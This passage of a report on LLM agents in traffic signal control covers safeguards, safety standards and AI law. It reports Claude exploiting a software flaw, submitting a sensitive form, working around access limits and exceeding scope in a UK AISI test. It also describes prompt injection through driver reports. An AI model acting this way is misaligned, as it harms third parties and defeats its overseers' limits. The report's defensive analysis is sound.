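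The review probably misses some field evidence. Its reference list omits Traffic-R1 and VLMLight, and the Chinese trial would probably count as E3, since the scale includes supervised and limited pilots. The review also relies on public reports in English, so systems that companies or road agencies tested privately would not appear.

The lack of evidence about failures is more serious. Sabir and colleagues found only partial evidence on robustness for 28 groups and inadequate evidence for the other 14. They want tests with failed sensors, failed tools and rare events. No group fully tested what happens when sources conflict, though such conflicts are routine in incident response. For example, one caller may report a crash in lane 1 while another reports it in lane 2.

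Response times can also be much longer when an agent uses tools. TransitGPT, which answers questions about public transport by writing and running code, took 12 to 21 seconds per answer in figures that Sabir and colleagues cite. That would be fast enough for most questions from an operator. Letting TransitGPT retry failed code raised its accuracy with GPT-4o from 74% to 90%.

### Should a language model set the timing?

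Road agencies have so far given narrower tasks to other kinds of software, as in Tennessee and Dallas. Zou and colleagues argue for giving an LLM more control because conventional controllers cope badly with events nobody planned for. Their incident results support this, as do the shorter delays Wei and colleagues measured after crashes. Newer LLMs would also probably make fewer mistakes than the ones in these tests, which date from about 2024 and early 2025.

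Sabir and colleagues would use LLMs to interpret incidents, suggest strategies and configure controllers. They would leave timing, hard limits, fallback and final authority with verified controllers and accountable people until fair comparisons and field trials justify a change. Wei and colleagues largely agree about timing, since their LLM never chooses a phase. The dispute is mainly about degree 4, where the evidence for LLMs is weakest. In routine traffic, Traffic-R1 was only slightly better than an almost instant formula that an engineer can check by hand.

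Even in the incident tests, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the LLM. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, the LLM received a report of the crash, but the conventional controller did not. An operator could supply the same information by marking a lane as blocked on a screen, and ordinary code could then set that lane's weight to zero. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also produced identical delays once they could consult the past incidents, which suggests that much of the answer came from those incidents.

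Sabir and colleagues propose comparing four arrangements on the same traffic: the conventional system alone, an LLM alone, an LLM that directs the conventional system, and that combination with safety checks and a fallback. For incidents, an agency should also compare these with an operator using the blocked-lane button. If the operator does as well as the LLM on ordinary crashes, the LLM is worth using only if it helps with reports the button can't convey, such as a ladder in the road or a marathon that has left its planned route. The test should therefore include many such reports.

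## Which agent failures would traffic safeguards miss, and what would catch them?

The safeguards at a junction catch commands that are illegal there, such as two conflicting greens. An LLM agent would mostly fail in other ways. It could load an approved plan for a crash it has misunderstood, act on old data, or use a system unrelated to its task. The conflict monitor would detect none of these failures. Catching them requires a separate program between the agent and the controllers, called the gate below, which applies fixed rules about traffic, timing and permissions. Some failures also require changes to what the agent can read.

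### Misread incidents

Suppose police log a northbound crash and note that one car has ended up on the southbound side. An agent could record a southbound obstruction and propose the approved southbound diversion. The command would have the correct form, and the agent's explanation would probably be fluent.

Sabir and colleagues would treat an agent's understanding of events as "a decision-support hypothesis rather than verified truth". One test is whether traffic shows the effects that the reported event should have. If the agent reports a blocked southbound lane while southbound traffic passes every detector at 65 mph, the gate can hold the diversion until an operator has checked a camera.

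This check is weakest for hazards that have not yet slowed traffic. In those cases, the agent could still post a temporary warning, but it should wait for camera confirmation before diverting traffic.

The form can also require the agent to quote the words in the log that support each entry. Ordinary code can confirm that those words are in the log, which catches invented evidence. This check would not catch the southbound error, because the log does mention the southbound side.

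### Answers that vary or arrive late

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the randomness in an LLM's answers can make the parameters it sets inconsistent. Engineers can reduce this randomness, but a small difference in the input, such as a new timestamp, may still change the answer.

Asking the agent three times and taking the majority answer helps with random errors. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. But three answers based on the same misleading log will tend to make the same mistake. Disagreement among the answers is probably more useful than the majority, because the gate can pass those cases to an operator.

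An agent that reconsiders its response to a crash every minute might also alternate between two reasonable plans. To prevent this, the gate can require each plan to run for a minimum time unless a lane opens or closes. That rule would also keep a bad plan running, so operators need to be able to cancel a plan at any time.

A timeout handles a missing reply but not a late one. Suppose the signals return to their time-of-day plan after 10 seconds without a reply, and the agent's diversion arrives three minutes later, when the closed lane has reopened. The gate should reject any command based on data more than, say, 60 seconds old. It should calculate the data's age from its own record of what it sent to the agent, because the agent could write the wrong time.

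### Instructions hidden in a report

An LLM receives both its instructions and its data as text, so it could treat a sentence in a message from the public as an order from the agency. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Wei and colleagues expect incident descriptions to come from models that read camera images, or from drivers who send reports through navigation apps. Driver reports would let anyone with a phone send text to the agent.

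Dividing the work between two models is safer than searching messages for suspicious phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. The first model, which has no tools, reads the raw message and fills in a form with the time, a location from a fixed list and a type of incident from another list, the same three items that Wei and colleagues use. Ordinary code discards everything else. The second model chooses the plan and receives only the form, which has no field for an order hidden in the message.

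An attacker can still report a crash that never happened, so the system must still check reports against detectors and cameras. It should also count fifty reports through one public app as one source, since a single person may have sent them all. The form also removes the detail that makes language useful. For example, a marathon that has left its planned route may fit none of the listed types, and the first model would have to mark it "other" and send it to an operator.

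### The same error at many junctions

Suppose agents control 100 junctions and each makes a wrong choice 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, about one junction is wrong at any moment, and its neighbours can usually absorb the effect. But if all the agents use the same model and receive the same reports, a misleading report could make all 100 wrong at once. If that happened 1% of the time and the agents were otherwise right, the average error rate would still be 1%, so a test that measures only accuracy would not distinguish the two cases.

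The gate can limit how many junctions agents may change within a given period, counting commands from all copies together. If an evacuation requires more changes, an operator could raise the limit.

Adding more agents is a less reliable remedy. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using the same model for every agent in each comparison. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The targets for catching cases and controlling costs could not both be met, so the agents had to choose a balance. With three of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 35 to 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. With the other two, the gap was about 1 and 5 points.

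Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, and when they found a harmful result, they were less likely to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, though the link was weaker in a second task, a news recommender. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with a designated safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the program.

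A traffic agent for one district could clear its own queue by sending cars onto a full road in the next district, and each district's agent could assume the other was responsible for the blocked junction. A safety lead might help, but Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's Claude models, and only on office and programming tasks. A fixed rule that checks the queues in both districts doesn't depend on any agent taking responsibility.

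### Changes after an update

CISA and its partners list model drift as a risk of AI in industrial control. An agency can guard against unannounced changes by assigning a release number to each tested combination of model, instructions, tools and stored examples. The gate then accepts commands only from approved releases and records the release number with each command.

The stored examples belong in that list because they can change the agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same, as the virtual traffic police officer's saved feedback did. An agency could freeze the examples during live operation and test additions as it would any other change.

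If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the agency relies on the supplier's label to know which version is running. It can check for changes by sending the same test cases every night. With 200 cases and a normal error rate of 2%, it should expect about four errors. If the rate rose to 5%, it would see about ten, which is unlikely to happen by chance. A rise to 3% would produce only about six, which happens fairly often at the normal rate, so small changes could go unnoticed for weeks.

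A new model would still need testing even if its supplier announced that it was better. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, the most capable model had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news recommender.

### Actions outside the task

Agents sometimes use their tools in ways nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around limits on the data and pages it could reach. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

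In a more serious case, a model tested by the UK AI Security Institute went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The test was a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off, so the rate does not carry over to a traffic agent. But a written task is not enough to confine an agent with wider access.

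In an earlier assessment of incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. A traffic agent would receive almost identical inputs as it moved from simulation to shadow mode to live control, so it could similarly mistake a real road for a simulated one. The agency should make that mistake harmless, for example by giving the copy in shadow mode no password or network route to the signals.

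Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks a flagged action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can miss attempts, and in traffic management, ending the task could leave a diversion sign on with no agent to cancel it.

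Permissions are a firmer barrier, and road agencies already use them for people. *Cybersecurity for TSMO Peer Exchange*, the report of a September 2025 meeting of US road agencies, describes state transport departments that restrict administrative access to critical systems, separate signal networks from office networks, or give vendors passwords that expire. One participant said, "You can't accidentally break what you can't touch." An agent's account could be limited in the same way, so that it can send commands only to the gate.

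Permissions do not prevent an agent from misusing the access it has. If the gate lets an agent add up to 10 seconds to a green, the agent could add 10 seconds five times. The gate therefore has to check the signal plan that would result from each command, including every change already in force, rather than the command alone.

### A checked rule and a simple standby

Engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance. Lui Sha and colleagues developed one well-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. In it, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify proposes each action, and a small, thoroughly tested program either accepts the action or hands control to a simple standby controller. Shielding, a related method from reinforcement learning, can remove unsafe options before the controller chooses, as the mask on Interstate 24 in Tennessee does. It can also replace an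 unsafe choice afterwards, as the safety guards there do.

The filter in *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* works similarly, with the forecasting controller as its fallback. But that controller depends on a neural network, which is harder to verify than a timed plan. The LLM's answer form also includes a safety check that the LLM fills in itself, and the sample answer is "No constraint violation detected." The filter should ignore that entry, since an LLM that has overlooked a problem will probably report that there is none.

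Runtime assurance works only if the standby can still reach safety from every state that the gate permits. Let R be the set of recoverable states, meaning the traffic conditions from which the standby can prevent serious harm. The gate accepts an action a in state x only if

next(x, a, d) is in R for every d

where d stands for everything outside the gate's control before its next check, such as how many cars arrive. If traffic starts in R, an accepted action keeps it there. If the gate rejects the action, the standby keeps it there. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so traffic stays in R whatever the agent proposes.

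Suppose a road between two junctions holds 40 cars per lane, and the standby prevents an overflow by turning the upstream light red. In the worst case, the count is 10 seconds old, the green has just started and must last 10 seconds, and the yellow takes another 4. At one car every 2 seconds, 12 more cars enter each lane in those 24 seconds. The standby therefore has to take over by the time the count reaches 28 cars per lane. If the gate handed over control at 35, the road would overflow even if the standby worked perfectly.

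The conflict monitor meets the condition easily, because a junction can start flashing from any display. The condition is harder to meet across a road network, because returning to the timed plan may not clear queues from several junctions once they block one another in a loop. The guarantee also depends on accurate measurements. A detector that misses a third of the cars would count only 27 when the road was full.

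### A diversion through twelve junctions

Suppose a crash blocks two lanes of a highway. The approved diversion leaves by an exit ramp and passes through twelve signals on a parallel road. Every signal has a 90-second cycle, with 50 seconds of green for the parallel road, 30 for the side street and 10 for the two clearance intervals. For simplicity, assume a single lane and no turning traffic. One car crosses every 2 seconds of green, so each signal can pass 25 cars per cycle on the parallel road, but the diversion will bring 30 per cycle.

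The agent can send only the first six items in this table, and the gate adds the seventh.

| Item | What the gate accepts |
|---|---|
| Incident | An open incident whose direction and lanes an operator has confirmed |
| Plan | A number from the approved list for that direction |
| Junctions | Up to twelve, all on the plan's route |
| Extra green for the parallel road | 0 to 10 whole seconds at each junction, taken from the side street |
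| Sign off | At least 3 minutes before the signals return to their previous plan |
| End time | At most 30 minutes after the start |
| Age of data | At most 60 seconds |

The format has no item for yellow, all-red or pedestrian times, so the agent cannot request changes to them. A plan for the wrong side of the highway would fail the second check, provided the operator had entered the direction correctly.

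The agent first proposes 10 extra seconds of green at all twelve junctions for 30 minutes, which would let each signal pass 30 cars a cycle. This is feasible at eleven of them. At junction 5, the parallel road is 70 feet wide, and pedestrians who cross it during the side-street green need 7 seconds of walk signal and 20 more to finish. The side street must therefore keep 27 seconds and can give up only 3, so junction 5 can pass an average of only 26.5 cars a cycle.

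The gate rejects the whole proposal and returns the reason, rather than cutting the change at junction 5 to 3 seconds and accepting the rest. Changing one signal can be safe when it stands alone, but in a coordinated plan it creates a new plan that nobody has checked. Here, each junction would be within its own limits, but 30 cars a cycle would enter the road before junction 5 and only 26.5 would leave. As in the previous example, that road has room for 40 cars. If its highest count starts at 12 and grows by 3.5 a cycle, it passes the limit of 28 in the fifth cycle, and the road fills after eight cycles, or 12 minutes.

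The agent next proposes 3 extra seconds everywhere. The road before junction 5 would then be stable, but the excess cars would wait on the exit ramp instead. Over 30 minutes, or 20 cycles, 70 cars would collect on a ramp that holds 60, and the queue would reach the highway, so the network check rejects this proposal too.

A third proposal keeps the 3 seconds but shortens the plan to 15 minutes, with the diversion sign on for the first 12 because drivers who have already passed it keep arriving for about 3 minutes after it turns off. The ramp queue reaches 35 cars, which passes the gate's check, and the request goes to an operator for approval. If this proposal had failed, the case would have gone straight to the operator, because with unlimited attempts an agent might find a gap in the rules.

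After approval, the gate requests confirmation from all twelve controllers that they can run the plan. It sends a common start time only after all have confirmed, so a lost message cannot leave half the route on the old plan. Each controller stores its previous plan and the end time, and returns to that plan at the end time without further instructions. If a controller can't store an end time, a small program in the cabinet has to do it.

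When the signals return to the old plan, they pass 25 cars a cycle again. If arrivals have fallen to 15 a cycle, the ramp clears in about five minutes. But if the sign has stayed on, 30 cars a cycle keep coming, and the ramp overflows in seven and a half minutes. So the sign needs its own timer, and an operator needs an alarm if the sign fails to switch off.

The agent might request another 15 minutes just before the plan ends. The gate would start from the 35 cars already on the ramp, predict 70 cars and reject the request. The agent therefore can't get a rejected long plan through by splitting it into two short ones.

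While the plan runs, the gate also checks the actual count. If it switches the sign off early and restores the old plan, the ramp still gains 5 cars a cycle for two cycles as diverted drivers arrive, so the gate should act at 50 cars. That margin is too small if navigation apps send more drivers than expected. At 40 arrivals a cycle, 30 more cars would join in those two cycles, and the gate would have to act at 30. The 15-minute plan would then fail the check, although a 12-minute plan would pass. A larger safety margin makes the agent less useful, so the agency has to choose the worst case it will plan for.

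### From replay to limited control

In May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released guidance on AI agents. According to TechInformed, it advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks before they give agents more autonomy. For the diversion agent, the steps could look like this, with thresholds that are only examples:

| Stage | Effect of the agent's output | Test before entry | Stop condition |
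|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | None, engineers score it | Engineers have written the correct answers for 3,000 cases | A plan for the wrong road or direction |
| Simulation | Changes simulated signals | No serious error in the 3,000 cases | An overflow that the gate did not prevent |
| Shadow mode | None, engineers log it on live data | The gate blocks every bad command planted by testers | An attempt to use a tool outside the task |
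| Advice | An operator approves or rejects each plan | A month in shadow mode without a serious error | Operators approve planted errors |
| Limited control | Runs approved plans on one route for up to 15 minutes | Three months of advice without a serious error | A queue limit, lost detector data or an unapproved release |

In the last stage, the agent would not wait for approval before starting a plan that passes the gate. An operator would still confirm the incident and could cancel the plan.

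The early stages have to supply most of the evidence about error rates. If 3,000 independent cases produce no serious error, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. A route that needs two diversions a week would produce only 26 in three months, and 26 successes are compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%. Three months without an error are therefore weak grounds for adding routes or allowing longer plans. The live stages are for finding problems that recordings can't contain, such as drivers ignoring a sign or a sign failing to switch off.

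When a stop condition occurs, the gate should reject new commands and end any running diversion in the safe order, starting with the sign. The stop should latch, as a conflict fault does, until an engineer has reviewed the logs. Otherwise the agent could restart, repeat the error and stop again several times in one evening.

Any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its stored examples creates a new release, which goes back to offline replay. The approved release can keep working in the meantime. If a supplier withdraws each model after six months and retesting takes two, the agency gets at most four months of live use from each version. It could negotiate a longer period or run a fixed copy of a model on its own computers. If a security flaw forces an immediate update, the agency should switch the agent off and let operators choose the diversions until the new release passes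 its tests.

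## What proof do safety standards and AI law require?

An LLM agent that passes 3,000 test cases without a serious error probably makes serious errors in fewer than 0.1% of its decisions. If it chose a signal phase every 20 seconds, it could still make a serious error about every six hours. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety equipment, has targets below one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Nobody can test an LLM to that level, so engineers who follow the standard would put the safety function in a simpler device. The law is less demanding. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require risk management, logs and human oversight for many systems that adjust traffic lights, but it sets no maximum failure rate. US federal road rules do not address LLM agents.

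### From a hazard to a failure target

IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable systems that protect people from harm. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong, how often it could happen, and how severe the harm could be. For each hazard that is too risky, they define a safety function, an action that puts the equipment into a safe state or keeps it there. For example, the conflict monitor switches the traffic signals to flashing.

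Suppose a junction's controller would show conflicting greens once in ten years, and one in ten of these faults would cause a serious crash. Without a monitor, each junction would have one such crash per century. An agency with 1,000 junctions might tolerate one every 20 years across the city, which is one per junction every 20,000 years. The monitor would have to cut the risk by a factor of 200, so it could fail on at most 0.5% of the occasions when it is needed.

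The size of that reduction determines the safety integrity level (SIL):

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column applies to functions that are called on at most once a year, so the monitor in the example needs SIL 2. The hourly targets apply to functions in frequent or constant use, which would include an LLM if its choice of phases were what kept vehicles from colliding.

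These figures measure random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. Software failures come from design errors, so IEC 61508 requires methods of specification, design and testing that get stricter at each level. The 2010 edition lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. Nobody specified what each of the billions of numbers in an LLM's network should do, so its developers could not follow many of the required methods, and the evidence would have to come mostly from testing.

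### Thirty million hours without a failure

If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). A rate high enough to make that chance less than 5% is implausible after a clean test. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives

λ = 3.0 / T

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the bottom of the SIL 2 range, a tester therefore needs 30 million hours without a failure. That would take one junction about 3,400 years and 1,000 junctions about 3.4 years. A single failure raises the bound to 4.7/T and lengthens the test to 5.4 years.

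The target is reasonable, because 1,000 junctions that only just met it would together have about one dangerous failure every 14 months.

Adding up hours across junctions works only if their failures are independent. An LLM that misreads a certain kind of report will misread it at every junction, so if no junction receives such a report, a thousand copies provide no more evidence about that failure than one does. The model also has to stay the same, because the count starts again with each new version. If an agency gets four months of live use from each version, as in the earlier example, 1,000 junctions provide 2.9 million hours, which gives a bound of about 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times too high.

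Simulation is faster, but simulating 30 million hours at one choice every 20 seconds would still require 5.4 billion choices, and the result would cover only situations the simulator can produce. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing could not establish such low failure rates even for conventional flight software.

Nobody has shown that a police officer directing traffic meets the target either, which is a good reason to compare an agent's decisions with those of the people who would otherwise make them. But this lack of proof doesn't justify removing the monitor, which normally stays connected when an officer operates the signal by hand.

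### Moving the safety function out of the model

Suppose an agency let an LLM replace the controller's program and kept the conflict monitor. A dangerous failure would then require two things to go wrong:

dangerous failures per hour = rate of conflicting greens × chance that the monitor misses one

If the LLM caused conflicting greens once in 10,000 hours and the monitor missed one in 1,000 of them, undetected conflicts would occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The agency could show the LLM's rate with 30,000 hours of operation without a conflict, which ten junctions would provide in about four months. To show the monitor's rate, testers would create 3,000 conflicts on purpose, which an automated test bench could run in a day. Testing the two separately replaces 30 million hours of testing with an amount an agency could manage.

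The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, which is another reason to keep the agent off the monitor's network port. The agency also has to allow for monitors that break after bench testing. If a monitor develops hidden faults at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and a technician tests it once a year, the average chance that it is broken when needed is half the rate times the interval between tests, or 0.09%. With a test every five years, the chance is 0.4%, four times what the calculation allows.

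IEC 61508 also bars engineers from claiming a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for a control system unless they developed it as a safety system, however good its record. A clean record would therefore not justify removing the monitor.

This approach works only if a simple device can detect the hazard. Conflicting greens are easy to detect because they show up as voltages. A queue that is about to overflow is harder to detect, but the gate described earlier can do so with ordinary code that engineers can develop by the standard's methods. No such device can yet confirm that a lane is clear, so a person still decides whether to reopen it.

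### Standards for AI, and the safety case

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from two international standards bodies, gives guidance on applying functional safety to AI but sets no requirements. It sorts uses of AI by role, from level A, where the AI is part of a safety system, to level D, where the AI is separated from the safety system so that it can't affect it. An LLM agent behind a conflict monitor would probably be level C, because it is not part of the safety function but its mistakes can make that function act more often.

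The report also sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technologies with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. An LLM that reads unrestricted text seems to belong in class III, which is a strong argument against giving it a level A role. The committee's planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Requirements would be more useful to a road agency because the agency could write them into a contract.

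A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For the diversion agent, the main claim might be that no diversion will push a queue back onto the highway. That depends on further claims:

- The gate rejects every plan that would overflow the ramp.
- The detectors count at least 95% of the cars.
- The agent has no other route to the signals.

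If nobody had checked the detectors, the main claim would be unsupported even if test results showed that the gate's calculation was correct. Writing out the argument exposes that gap and shows which evidence an update affects. A new model would not affect the detector tests, but a new tool might give the agent another route to the signals.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that its safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A reviewer who did not write the case should therefore try to disprove it, especially now that an LLM can write a convincing one in an afternoon.

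### Which traffic systems does the EU AI Act cover?

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies directly. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the definition of "safety component". In the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the term covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. The second category can include software that nobody designed for safety, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out.

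The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released in May, explain how the Commission would apply the definition. For infrastructure they read it narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system has to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, and the draft excludes software that only improves efficiency or supplies information. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives these road examples:

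| AI system | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes |
| Gives some road users priority at signals | Yes |
| Translates between a control centre and drivers | Yes |
| Detects heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes |
| Analyses traffic flow without triggering any changes | No |
| Predicts when equipment will need maintenance | No |

Based on the first example, an LLM agent at degree 2, 3 or 4 would probably be high-risk, since its output changes the signals. Degree 1 is less clear. An agent that only recommends timings to reduce delay resembles the flow analysis in the table. But the draft lists detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm as a safety function, so an agent that warns operators about a car stopped in a lane could be high-risk. Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement has no effect on the classification,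 so an agent could be high-risk even if an operator approves each action.

The Commission's reasoning is not entirely consistent. It excludes flow analysis partly because traffic systems can work without it, yet the Act's explanatory text (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 55*) describes safety components as systems that are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A junction with backup plans can work without an LLM agent, which could support either classifying the agent as a safety component or excluding it.

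The draft also requires the agency using the system to be a "critical entity", a condition that Annex III does not mention. A critical entity is an organisation that its government has designated under a 2022 directive on resilience. The directive's list of road authorities leaves out public bodies for which traffic management is not an essential part of their work, which may exclude many city councils. The same agent could therefore be high-risk on a national motorway but not in a nearby city. In September 2025, most governments had not yet implemented the directive, according to Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive*.

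The guidelines do not appear to be final. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still describes them as a draft, with a consultation that ran until 23 July 2026. According to Secure Privacy, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not include an adoption in its 24 November list of official developments. Even the final version will be advisory, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

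### What a high-risk system has to have

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, document the design, record events automatically, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. For infrastructure systems, the provider checks its own compliance, without an outside inspector.

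Human oversight is also required. The provider must design the system so that the people supervising it can stop it in a safe state and stay aware of automation bias. An agency that uses the system must assign trained supervisors, follow the provider's instructions and keep the logs for at least six months.

None of this sets a maximum failure rate like those in IEC 61508. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, and a provider that follows the EU's official ones is presumed to comply. But by October 2026 only one was available, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). An agency that wants a maximum failure rate would have to set its own.

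A road agency that connected a general LLM to its signals would probably also become the provider, even if it didn't intend to. Under the draft guidelines, anyone who adapts a general-purpose AI system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. The LLM's supplier might have these duties too if it advertised the system for almost any purpose and did not clearly exclude high-risk uses. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reports business groups' objection that this could classify too many general-purpose systems as high-risk.

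An update needs a new assessment only if it is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider could therefore avoid repeating the assessment by describing regular model updates in the first one. That would be reasonable if the plan included full retesting of each release, but much less so if the provider merely mentioned that the model would change.

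Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths, serious injuries and any "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A two-hour citywide traffic jam caused by an agent is reversible, so it might not count unless it led to some other serious harm, for example by delaying an ambulance. An agency that wants to learn from near misses will need its own reporting system.

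The duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them from 2 August 2026, partly because the standards were late. The regulation has applied since 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026). McCann FitzGerald reports that systems in use by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though the Commission's draft still gives the old date as the cut-off. Whichever cut-off applies, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so most road agencies could use the exemption for less than three years after the duties begin.

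### Advice from CISA and its partners

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners addresses LLMs more directly than the AI Act does. It covers operational technology (OT), the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Its examples of systems that can harm people include those that "automate the flow of vehicle traffic". The guidance concludes that LLMs and similar AI "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they may be too unreliable.

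The CISA document does not define "safety decision". Read narrowly, the term covers the work of a safety function, such as detecting conflicting greens or timing the yellow. Read broadly, it includes any choice that could hurt someone, such as sending lorries towards a low bridge. The narrow reading fits the rest of the document better, because CISA also gives advice on AI that actively changes control logic, which would make little sense if such AI were always unacceptable. But the broad reading is a useful warning for degree 2. Choosing an approved diversion is a safety decision if only the agent's judgment keeps lorries away from the bridge, but it is closer to an ordinary operating decision if a fixed rule rejects that route.

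CISA advises owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". This allows some unsupervised control, but CISA gives no figure for how much. It also states that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", so an agency could not blame the model for a missing safeguard.

Failsafe mechanisms should let an AI system "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". Owners should expand their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways the system can fail and how to bypass or replace it. For the diversion agent, that would include a written procedure for switching off the signs if the agent stopped halfway through a plan.

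CISA also prefers designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent route back in. An agent at degree 1 can work that way because an operator enters the commands. Agents at degrees 2 to 4 need a route for their commands, so the gate should be the only route in.

All of this is voluntary, and US federal road rules add few binding requirements. Part 940 would require a systems engineering analysis for a federally funded project that used an LLM agent, as it does for other new traffic technology. The national manual on signs and signals governs what drivers see, regardless of which program chose it. Neither sets a maximum failure rate for the software that selects a plan.

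An agency can use a contract to make the advice binding on its supplier. CISA recommends terms that require vendors to disclose the AI in their products, report signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and let the operator disable AI features. A road agency could also set a maximum error rate, specify the number of test cases needed to show it, and require the supplier to rerun them for every new model.

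## Do the lessons of road traffic hold for power, water and air traffic?

Most of them do, but the simplest one, stopping when there may be a fault, often fails. Traffic signals can flash red at a junction. But a power grid has to keep supply equal to demand every second, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air, so after a fault these systems have to keep running in a simpler way. Water systems fall between these cases, because storage tanks can supply a town for hours after a treatment plant shuts down.

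| | Road junction | Power grid | Water supply | Air traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Flashing red | One line can be off, the whole grid cannot | Treatment can stop while tanks last | Only on the ground |
| Time to harm | Seconds | Under a second to minutes | Seconds for pressure, hours for tank levels | About a minute for a conflict, hours for congestion |
| Can operators undo an action? | Usually, once queues clear | A switch, yes, but a blackout takes hours to reverse | Not after people drink the water | A route, yes, if there is time and fuel |
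| Spread of a local fault | Nearby junctions | The whole connected grid | Everyone downstream | Other airports, through delays |
| Independent layer | Conflict monitor | Protective relays | Interlocks | Collision-avoidance unit in each airliner |

Every sector has fast decisions and slow ones, and an LLM agent is a candidate only for the slow ones.

### Power: relays protect the line, not the supply

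The protective relay is the grid's nearest equivalent to a conflict monitor. It measures the current and voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker when they indicate a short circuit. One common type divides voltage by current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio falls, and its value shows roughly how far away the fault is. The relay and breaker usually disconnect the line in about a tenth of a second, without a command from the control room.

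Like a conflict monitor, a relay works whatever program is running above it, but tripping has different consequences. When a relay trips a line, the power that line was carrying immediately moves to other lines. Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 500 megawatts (MW), carry 1,200 MW into a city. Each carries 400 MW, well within its rating. If one trips, the other two carry 600 MW each. If one of those then trips from the overload, the last line has to carry all 1,200 MW, so it trips too and the city loses power.

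Operators use contingency analysis to find this danger in advance. Every few minutes, software simulates the loss of each line and generator in turn and checks whether the rest of the grid would stay within its limits. Engineers call this the N-1 test, because a grid of N parts has to keep working with one missing. The city's lines fail the test at 1,200 MW and pass at 1,000 MW.

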